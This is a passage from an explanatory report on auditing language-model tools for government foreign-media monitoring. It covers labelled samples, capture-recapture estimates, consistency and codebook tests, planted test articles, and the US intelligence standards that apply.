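5. Keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

Pfaff's article presents an argument but no experiment, and parts of the argument are weak. Her claim that AI can't generate new knowledge is out of date, and she supports it partly with text that language models generated about themselves. But the rest of her argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a tool can steer an analyst whether or not it thinks.

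CIA officials describe the same tools much more favourably. In the April 2026 speech described earlier, Michael Ellis, the deputy director, presented AI as a tool that helps analysts sort material, draft and check, but leaves the thinking to them. Government Executive, a trade publication on the US government, reports that he also expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents.

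The strongest argument on this side is that AI saves analysts time. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a well-trained model can take in raw data and update forecasts at a scale people can't match, leaving analysts free to decide what to ask and to check their sources for quality and bias. The earlier Cipher Brief article adds that AI can test a conclusion against rival explanations, which analysts have often found too slow to do thoroughly. If so, AI could reduce the kind of bias that misled West Midlands Police. But analysts would have to spend the saved time on checking, and their agency might ask them for more briefings instead.

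Pfaff and Ellis disagree most about the drafting of key judgements, the sentences in a report that ministers are most likely to read. Ellis treats AI drafting as help with the writing, whereas Pfaff treats drafting as part of the reasoning. The aircraft experiments suggest a reason to side with Pfaff. Participants had to answer before seeing the machine's advice and could then compare the two, but an analyst who starts from an AI draft has no earlier answer to compare it with.

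## Which checks carry over to language-model tools?

Agencies that let AI write drafts need ways to find its errors that don't depend on the analyst noticing them. Most of the checks that event-data researchers have used for decades still work on language models, because they compare a system's output with something outside it, regardless of how the system produced that output. Checks that depended on reading the software's rules have mostly stopped working. Language models also need some new checks, since they can give different answers when run twice on the same article.

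### A hand-labelled sample of live traffic

The basic check is to draw a random sample of the articles a system has processed, have people label them, and compare their labels with the system's. This finds false records, wrong actors and wrong places, and it works as well on a language model as on a word list.

The test sample should come from the articles the agency actually receives, because a vendor's test set may contain far more protests or far better English. It should also include articles the system rejected. Without those, the agency can measure precision but not recall.

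An agency should split the sample by region and language. Suppose 98% of a tool's articles are in English, where it gets 5% wrong, and 2% are in Burmese, where it gets 40% wrong. The overall error rate of 5.7% would hide the poor results in Burmese, and a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten Burmese articles. Labeling 200 articles in each language and then weighting the results by each language's share of the traffic is better. With 200 Burmese articles, the agency could estimate the Burmese error rate to within about seven percentage points.

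The people who label the sample need to read the original text, because a checker who reads the same machine translation as the software will not notice that the translation is wrong. Brandt and Sianan (2025) note in *Measurement of event data from text* that some of the "drop-off", the accuracy lost in going from expert coders to software, comes from translation, especially in languages with little text online.

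Each field in a record also needs its own score. Brandt and Sianan give the example "The prime minister attacked his opponent in the debate." A system can identify the right verb and still classify the event as physical conflict instead of verbal conflict. A single score for the whole record would not show which field was wrong.

Random samples are weakest at detecting rare events. If people read 300 rejected articles and find no missed threats, threats could still make up as much as 1% of all rejected articles. Northstar takes in a million articles a day, so it could be missing up to 10,000 threats a day. An agency that is mainly worried about missing rare events will need the independent records and planted articles described below.

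### How often do people agree?

Before an agency blames its software for a low score, it should measure how often two trained coders agree when they label the same articles independently. If they agree on 80% of articles, a tool that agrees with each of them on 78% is doing about as well as a person. If a vendor reports 95% on the same task, the agency should ask who labeled the test articles.

Disagreement also shows where the codebook is unclear. Improving the codebook usually takes less work than changing the model, and the improved codebook remains useful with whichever model the agency uses next.

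A model can be more accurate than a test based on human labels is able to show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one leading model had got wrong. For each group of four similar questions, four people answered one question, and the group was kept only if at least three of them were right. Even so, a single person was right only 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer put every miss down to human error. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. A strong model may therefore make fewer slips than one tired reader, and an agency that treats that reader's labels as the truth will count some of the model's correct answers as errors.

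In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) reread 50 answers that a small model had given about protests in the United States. The model was right in 24 cases, and in another five the human label was wrong. The usual remedy for wrong human labels is to have two or three people label each article and settle their disagreements together.

### Comparing two incomplete records

An independent record, such as CINEP's for Colombia, can reveal events that no article in the system reported. This check also works for language-model tools, provided the tool has not had access to the record. The record may be in the model's training data, or the tool's search may find it online, and then the tool's output is partly copied from the record. Halterman and Keith checked their own test data for this problem and judged the data mostly safe. An agency can reduce the risk by testing only on events that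 happened after the model's training data ends and by blocking the record's website from the search.

Most countries have no record as thorough as CINEP's, but two incomplete ones can still give an estimate of the total. Suppose a monitoring tool finds 60 protests in a month, an embassy's own log lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The tool found 30 of the embassy's 50 protests, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the protests, there were 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. The general formula is:

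total = events in A × events in B ÷ events in both = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different protests, so about 20 appear in neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about 15 either way.

The calculation assumes that the two records are independent, and they often aren't. If the tool and the embassy both rely on the same news agency, the formula estimates how many protests the agency reported. If the agency reported only half of all protests, the true total is 200.

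A milder version of the same problem arises because some protests are easier to notice than others. Suppose the figures for the capital and the provinces look like this:

| | Tool | Embassy | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |
| Provinces | 20 | 20 | 6 | 67 |
| Whole country, calculated at once | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Calculating the two areas separately gives 117 protests instead of 100, and shows that the tool finds fewer than a third of the protests in the provinces.

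Other faults push the estimate up. If ten of the tool's 60 protests never happened, the right calculation is 50 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 83. If five of the 30 shared protests go unmatched because the two records spell a town differently, the formula gives 120. People should therefore check both lists for false records and compare them by hand before calculating the estimate.

The ICEWS records for Colombia allow a rough test of the formula. Reuters stories gave attacks on civilians in 117 municipality-years, EFE stories gave 228, and 37 were in both. From these, the formula estimates a total of about 720, which is much closer to CINEP's 1,029 than the 308 that the two agencies supplied together, but still 30% too low. Coding errors seldom occur in both lists, so they inflate the estimate, and without them it would be even lower.

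Language models help with the matching, but they create a new way for two sources to depend on each other. If two ministries use tools built on the same model, both tools may miss the same events, and their agreement will make the formula underestimate how many are missing.

### Correcting a total with a small sample

A hand-labelled sample can also correct the system's totals. Suppose a model reads 10,000 articles from a neighbour's press and marks 1,000 as containing a threat. People then label a random 500, of which the model had marked 50. They reject 20 of those 50 and find five threats that the model missed. That leaves 35 articles with threats, or 7% of the sample, so the corrected total is about 700.

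In the sample, the model counted 15 threats too many, which is 3% of 500. Taking that from the model's overall figure gives the corrected share:

10% − (20 − 5) ÷ 500 = 7%

The margin of error depends on how often the model was wrong in the sample. The model made 25 mistakes in 500 articles, which gives a margin of about 1.9 points either way, so the true share is probably between 5.1% and 8.9%, or 510 to 890 articles.

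Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. An analyst who treated all 10,000 machine labels as facts would report 10%, give or take about 0.6 points. That range is narrower, but it excludes the best estimate.

Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method from political science, gives each hand-labelled article a weight that depends on its chance of being chosen. Here the chance was one in 20, so each mistake in the sample stands for 20 in the full collection. Correcting for the 20 false threats subtracts 400 from the total of 1,000, and correcting for the five missed ones adds 100, which gives 700, or 7% again.

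With these weights, an agency can sample the two groups of articles at different rates. It could label 250 of the 1,000 marked articles and 250 of the other 9,000, counting each mistake in the first group as four and each mistake in the second as 36. If mistakes were as common as before, the same total of 500 labels would give a margin of about 1.3 points. But the estimate of missed threats would rest on about three articles.

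The method protects the agency from a bad model's errors, but it saves much labour only if the model is accurate. People found 35 threats in the 500 articles, so their labels alone give an estimate of 7%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Adding the model's reading of the other 9,500 articles cut the margin only to 1.9 points, which the agency could also have achieved by labelling about 160 more articles. If the model had made seven mistakes in the sample instead of 25, the margin would have been about one point.

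Both methods also work for comparisons, such as checking whether hostile articles are more common in state-owned newspapers. Halterman and Keith cite a 2023 study by Egami and colleagues, who found that even quite accurate machine labels can badly distort such an analysis if nobody corrects them.

The correction assumes that people's labels are right and that the sample was drawn at random from the same articles as the total. A sample labelled in June can't reliably correct July's total if the agency added 40 outlets in between.

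### What an agency needs to keep

Storing articles and freezing versions matter more for language models than they did for word lists, because the models change so often. The version now includes the prompt, the codebook, the search settings and the reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues tested models on groups of four similar questions, asking each question four times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions correctly every time in 80.5% of the groups at high reasoning effort and in 63.1% at low effort.

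Freezing a model's version doesn't guarantee that an agency can reproduce an old answer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) had models choose between two options in tests with made-up words. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for only 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in the other, while random guessing would have done so for 25%. The paper reports that cloud-hosted models like GPT-4o vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Made-up words give a model little information, so its answers about a news report should be much steadier. Still, an agency should store each answer along with the version that produced it.

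An open list of sources is also still useful. It lets an analyst see whether a rise in hostile articles began in the week the agency added 40 websites. But for a tool that searches the web, the list shows only what the search could have returned. The agency also needs a log of the articles each search returned. Without one, nobody can tell whether the tool retrieved a report and left it out of the briefing or never retrieved it.

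### Does the tool give the same answer twice?

Word-list software always codes the same sentence the same way, so nobody had to test it for consistency. A language model may not, but an agency can run the same articles through it twice and count the records that change. If 50 of 1,000 records differ, at least one of the two answers for each of those 50 must be wrong, so the average error rate across the two runs is at least 2.5%. The test needs no human labels, and it shows which articles a person should read.

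Kelly and colleagues show how much one can miss by asking a model a question only once. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, and grouped the questions in fours that differed only in details such as names or the order of clauses. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
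| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when the models had to be right every time. Refusals to answer account for about four of those points.

These figures don't measure how often models misread the news, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. Many of the questions also involved images, which caused 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. Those results are more relevant to a ministry that monitors newspapers than to one that monitors television or screenshots.

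Repeated runs also miss errors that a model makes every time, such as mistaking one militia for another. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

Asking a second model may not help either, because models often fail on the same question. When 18 models were given four versions of a question about where objects were, 15 failed the same version and mostly answered the other three correctly. An agency that accepts a record because three models agree may be accepting a mistake that all three share.

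Changing a detail that shouldn't affect a model's answer is a harder test than repeating the same question. Halterman and Keith suggest seven such tests for models that code texts with a codebook. Four need no human labels, so an agency can run them before paying anyone to label articles.

| Test | What the agency does | Needs human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that the model uses only categories in the codebook | No |
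| Definitions | Gives the model a definition copied from the codebook and asks for its category | No |
| Examples | Does the same with the codebook's own examples | No |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | No |
| Exceptions | Adds an odd exception to a category and checks that the model applies it | Yes |
| Neutral names | Replaces the category names with "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on | Yes |
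| Swapped names | Gives each definition another category's name | Yes |

The test of exceptions added a rule to the codebook that a category did not apply if the article discussed an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to the article. The model had to answer correctly with both additions, with either one alone, and with neither. A model that ignores the codebook can get some of these four cases right, but not all of them.

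Halterman and Keith ran the tests on four small open models from 2024, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Three of the models did well at repeating the codebook's definitions and examples, but all four were sensitive to its order. A later study by He and colleagues found that reversing a codebook's order changed 21.2% of answers. The two models that went on to the harder tests did poorly on the elephant test and worse with neutral or swapped category names, which suggests that they relied on what a word like "riot" usually means.

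Codebooks often define terms in unusual ways. One American project counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while CAMEO, the codebook behind GDELT, does not. If a model labels protests without following either definition, its counts can't safely be compared with those in either database.

With instructions alone, the better of the two models had an F1 score of 0.57 on the Pakistani reports but only 0.21 on party manifestos, which had 142 categories. Training on labelled examples raised one model's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82, and took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. Training helped much less with long articles about American protests, raising the score from 0.65 to 0.72. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 0.51 on those articles. Halterman and Keith expected better models to beat these scores quickly, but thought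 the tests would remain useful.

An agency can also use the tests to find records that a person should review. If a record's category changes when the codebook is reversed, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a person should decide. He and colleagues suggest building this into the tool, which would name the codebook rule behind each label, report how uncertain it is and send doubtful cases to a person.

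### When analysts choose the model and the prompt

An analyst who wants to know whether a neighbouring country's press has turned hostile might try three models with five prompts each. Only some of the 15 combinations will show a rise in hostility, and the analyst may decide in good faith that the prompt with the clearest result was the best one.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, in 94.4% of comparisons between groups of texts with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Some combination also gave the correct conclusion in more than 96% of cases, so the choice of combination could decide what the analyst found.

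The 94.4% is the share of cases in which someone who kept trying different combinations could get a false result, not the share of such studies that are wrong. Larger models carried less risk. But an official who sees only the final graph can't tell how many combinations the analyst tried.

The analyst can reduce the problem by fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results, or by showing the range of results from all the combinations of model and prompt. Correcting each combination with the same hand-labelled sample should also bring the results closer together, because it removes the differences caused by the models' mistakes.

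### Checking citations and planting articles

Someone has to check each cited sentence in a briefing separately. They open the link and check whether the page supports the whole sentence, whether the sentence names the person who made the claim, and whether the page is the latest report on the subject.

Software can check every sentence first, and people can then correct its total in the same way as the count of threats. Suppose the software marks 25% of 2,000 cited sentences as unsupported. People check a random 200 of the 2,000 and find that the software wrongly marked 15 as unsupported and missed three others that were. The corrected share is 25% − (15 − 3) ÷ 200, or 19%, give or take about four points.

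Planted articles are the best way to measure what a tool leaves out. The agency writes 50 articles, each reporting an event that officials would want to know about, and adds them to a copy of the article store. It then asks the tool the usual questions. If 40 of the 50 events appear in the answers, the tool reported 80% of them, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The search log shows whether the search missed the other ten or the model left them out of the answers.

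Some of the planted articles should target known model errors. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. An agency could take a well-known border dispute and reverse who accused whom, or ask about a summit that never took place. It could also plant a report about a fictional new militia, since new armed groups have been the hardest actors for models to identify.

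Planted articles are probably easier to detect than real ones, because the person who writes them knows what the tool is meant to detect. The writers should copy the style of real local newspapers, in the original languages. The agency must also keep planted articles out of the live system, because a fictional clash in a real briefing would be a worse error than most of those the test might find.

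### Retesting whenever the model changes

An agency should repeat all these tests when it changes the model, the prompt or the search. A supplier may also change a model without telling anyone, so it is worth running a fixed set of a few hundred labelled articles every week and checking whether the answers change. The agency has to refresh that set from time to time, because articles from 2025 don't mention governments and armed groups that first appear in 2027.

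Hand-labelled samples can remove most of the jump in totals that a new model causes. In the earlier example of the ministry that changed its model, the old model reported 79 hostile articles and the new one 126, when the true number was 100. The old model missed 30 and wrongly flagged nine, so its corrected total is 79 + 30 − 9 = 100. The new model missed ten and wrongly flagged 36, so its corrected total is 126 + 10 − 36 = 100. In practice, the corrections would be estimated from a sample, so each total would have a margin of error, but the graph would no longer show a sudden rise in hostility in the month of the switch.

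An agency that has to drop a supplier within a week can still make this correction later if it kept the old answers and the articles.

### Checks that are no longer enough

Users of the older systems could look in the dictionary to find out why the system had coded the Pope's prayer meeting as a protest. A language model has no such dictionary, and although analysts can read its prompt and codebook, the tests with swapped names suggest that it may not follow them. Its own explanation is a poor substitute because it often omits the word that changed the answer.

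A single benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle a particular ministry's articles, and it usually comes from one run with one prompt. Two models with almost the same score can differ greatly in how often they get the same item right on every repeated run.

A vendor's accuracy figure was never very informative, and it is less so now because the product may contain a different model by the time the agency installs it. A buyer should ask for precision and recall in each language, measured on the buyer's own articles, and for a promise of notice before the model changes. Brandt and Sianan argue that precision is especially important in event data because false alarms can do so much harm, such as a record that a living world leader has been assassinated.

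### What the American standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has two public standards that bear on these tools. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs how analysts reason and write. Among other things, they must:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
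- explain how uncertain a judgement is, using fixed terms;
- separate information from assumptions and judgements;
- consider other explanations;
- say when a judgement has changed since an earlier report.

Among the fixed terms, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Each agency must also review its finished reports against the standards and report on these reviews every year.

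Reviewers applying these rules would catch a briefing that gave no sources or ignored an obvious alternative. But they judge the finished report, and the directive doesn't require anyone to test the software that helped write it. A reviewer can't tell from a well-sourced page that the search missed half of the provincial press. The directive also doesn't ensure that a tool uses "likely" correctly. An agency could test this by collecting 100 statements that the tool called likely and counting how many came true, which should be between 55 and 80.

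In a report for the Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) called for updating Directive 203 to make clear who owns the analysis when AI has contributed to it.

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, issued on 2 December 2024, covers the citation of public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new version is unclassified, so universities and companies can use it too. Under the standard, agencies should limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

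Pangea Research, which publishes guidance on open-source work, describes the main requirements. Analysts have to cite AI tools as sources, with enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. If a data provider did not create the information, the citation should name who did and say what the provider changed. Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a copy of any fast-changing source that shaped a report's conclusions.

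The standard requires a full analytic report to include citations that describe how reliable each source is. A daily media summary must identify its sources but doesn't have to describe their quality in as much depth, and an internal database needs only good record-keeping. Foreign media tools mostly produce summaries and databases, so the lighter rules apply to the products where language models probably do most of the writing. A year is also too short for someone checking in 2028 whether a trend from 2026 was real.

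Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post with a checklist for analysts, lists a tool's precision and recall among the details to cite. These figures would help readers if the agency had measured them on its own articles, but figures copied from a brochure may be wrong even if the citation is complete.

American law now goes further than either standard. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* reprints the statute as Congress amended it in December 2025. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk, including for machine translation, and each agency must track how well its AI performs. A 2023 amendment calls for guidelines on monitoring models continuously and on tracing which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires one. These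 provisions are close to the checks described here, but the 2025 amendment sets no deadline for the testing standards. The duties also apply only to intelligence agencies, so they don't cover a tool that the State Department gives to its press officers. An undated notice, ODNI's *Policies*, says that intelligence policies are under review to align them with executive direction, so the standards may also change.

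### Costs and secrecy

Most of the cost is people's time. The figures in the table are based on an assumed three minutes for a reader to label an article, five to check a cited sentence and 20 to write a planted article.

| Check | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Two people label 500 articles | 50 hours |
| Two people label 200 articles in each of ten languages | 200 hours |
| One person checks 200 cited sentences | 17 hours |
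| One person writes 50 planted articles | 17 hours |
| Repeated runs and a reversed codebook | Almost none, but the computing cost of those articles doubles or triples |

The expense grows quickly if an agency wants to follow a trend. With 500 labelled articles a month, the margin of error on the difference between two months is about 2.7 points, so a rise in threats from 7% to 9% could be due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A small foreign ministry may have nobody who reads Burmese, and so can't run the most important check in that language. Several ministries could share the labelling if they used the same codebook.

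Secrecy makes some checks impossible for outsiders. For example, nobody outside the CIA can sample the output of Osiris or compare its omissions with another record. Agencies also have good reasons to hide their source lists and search logs. A government that knows which outlets a ministry reads knows where to plant a story. Search logs can help spies, as November's breach of an American system suggests, but auditors need them too.

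Keeping some test material secret makes testing better. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers. An agency could likewise keep its labelled articles secret and publish the sample size, the date of the last test and its error rates for each language. That would reveal little about what it reads. Auditors with security clearance could check the figures, but the public would have to trust them.
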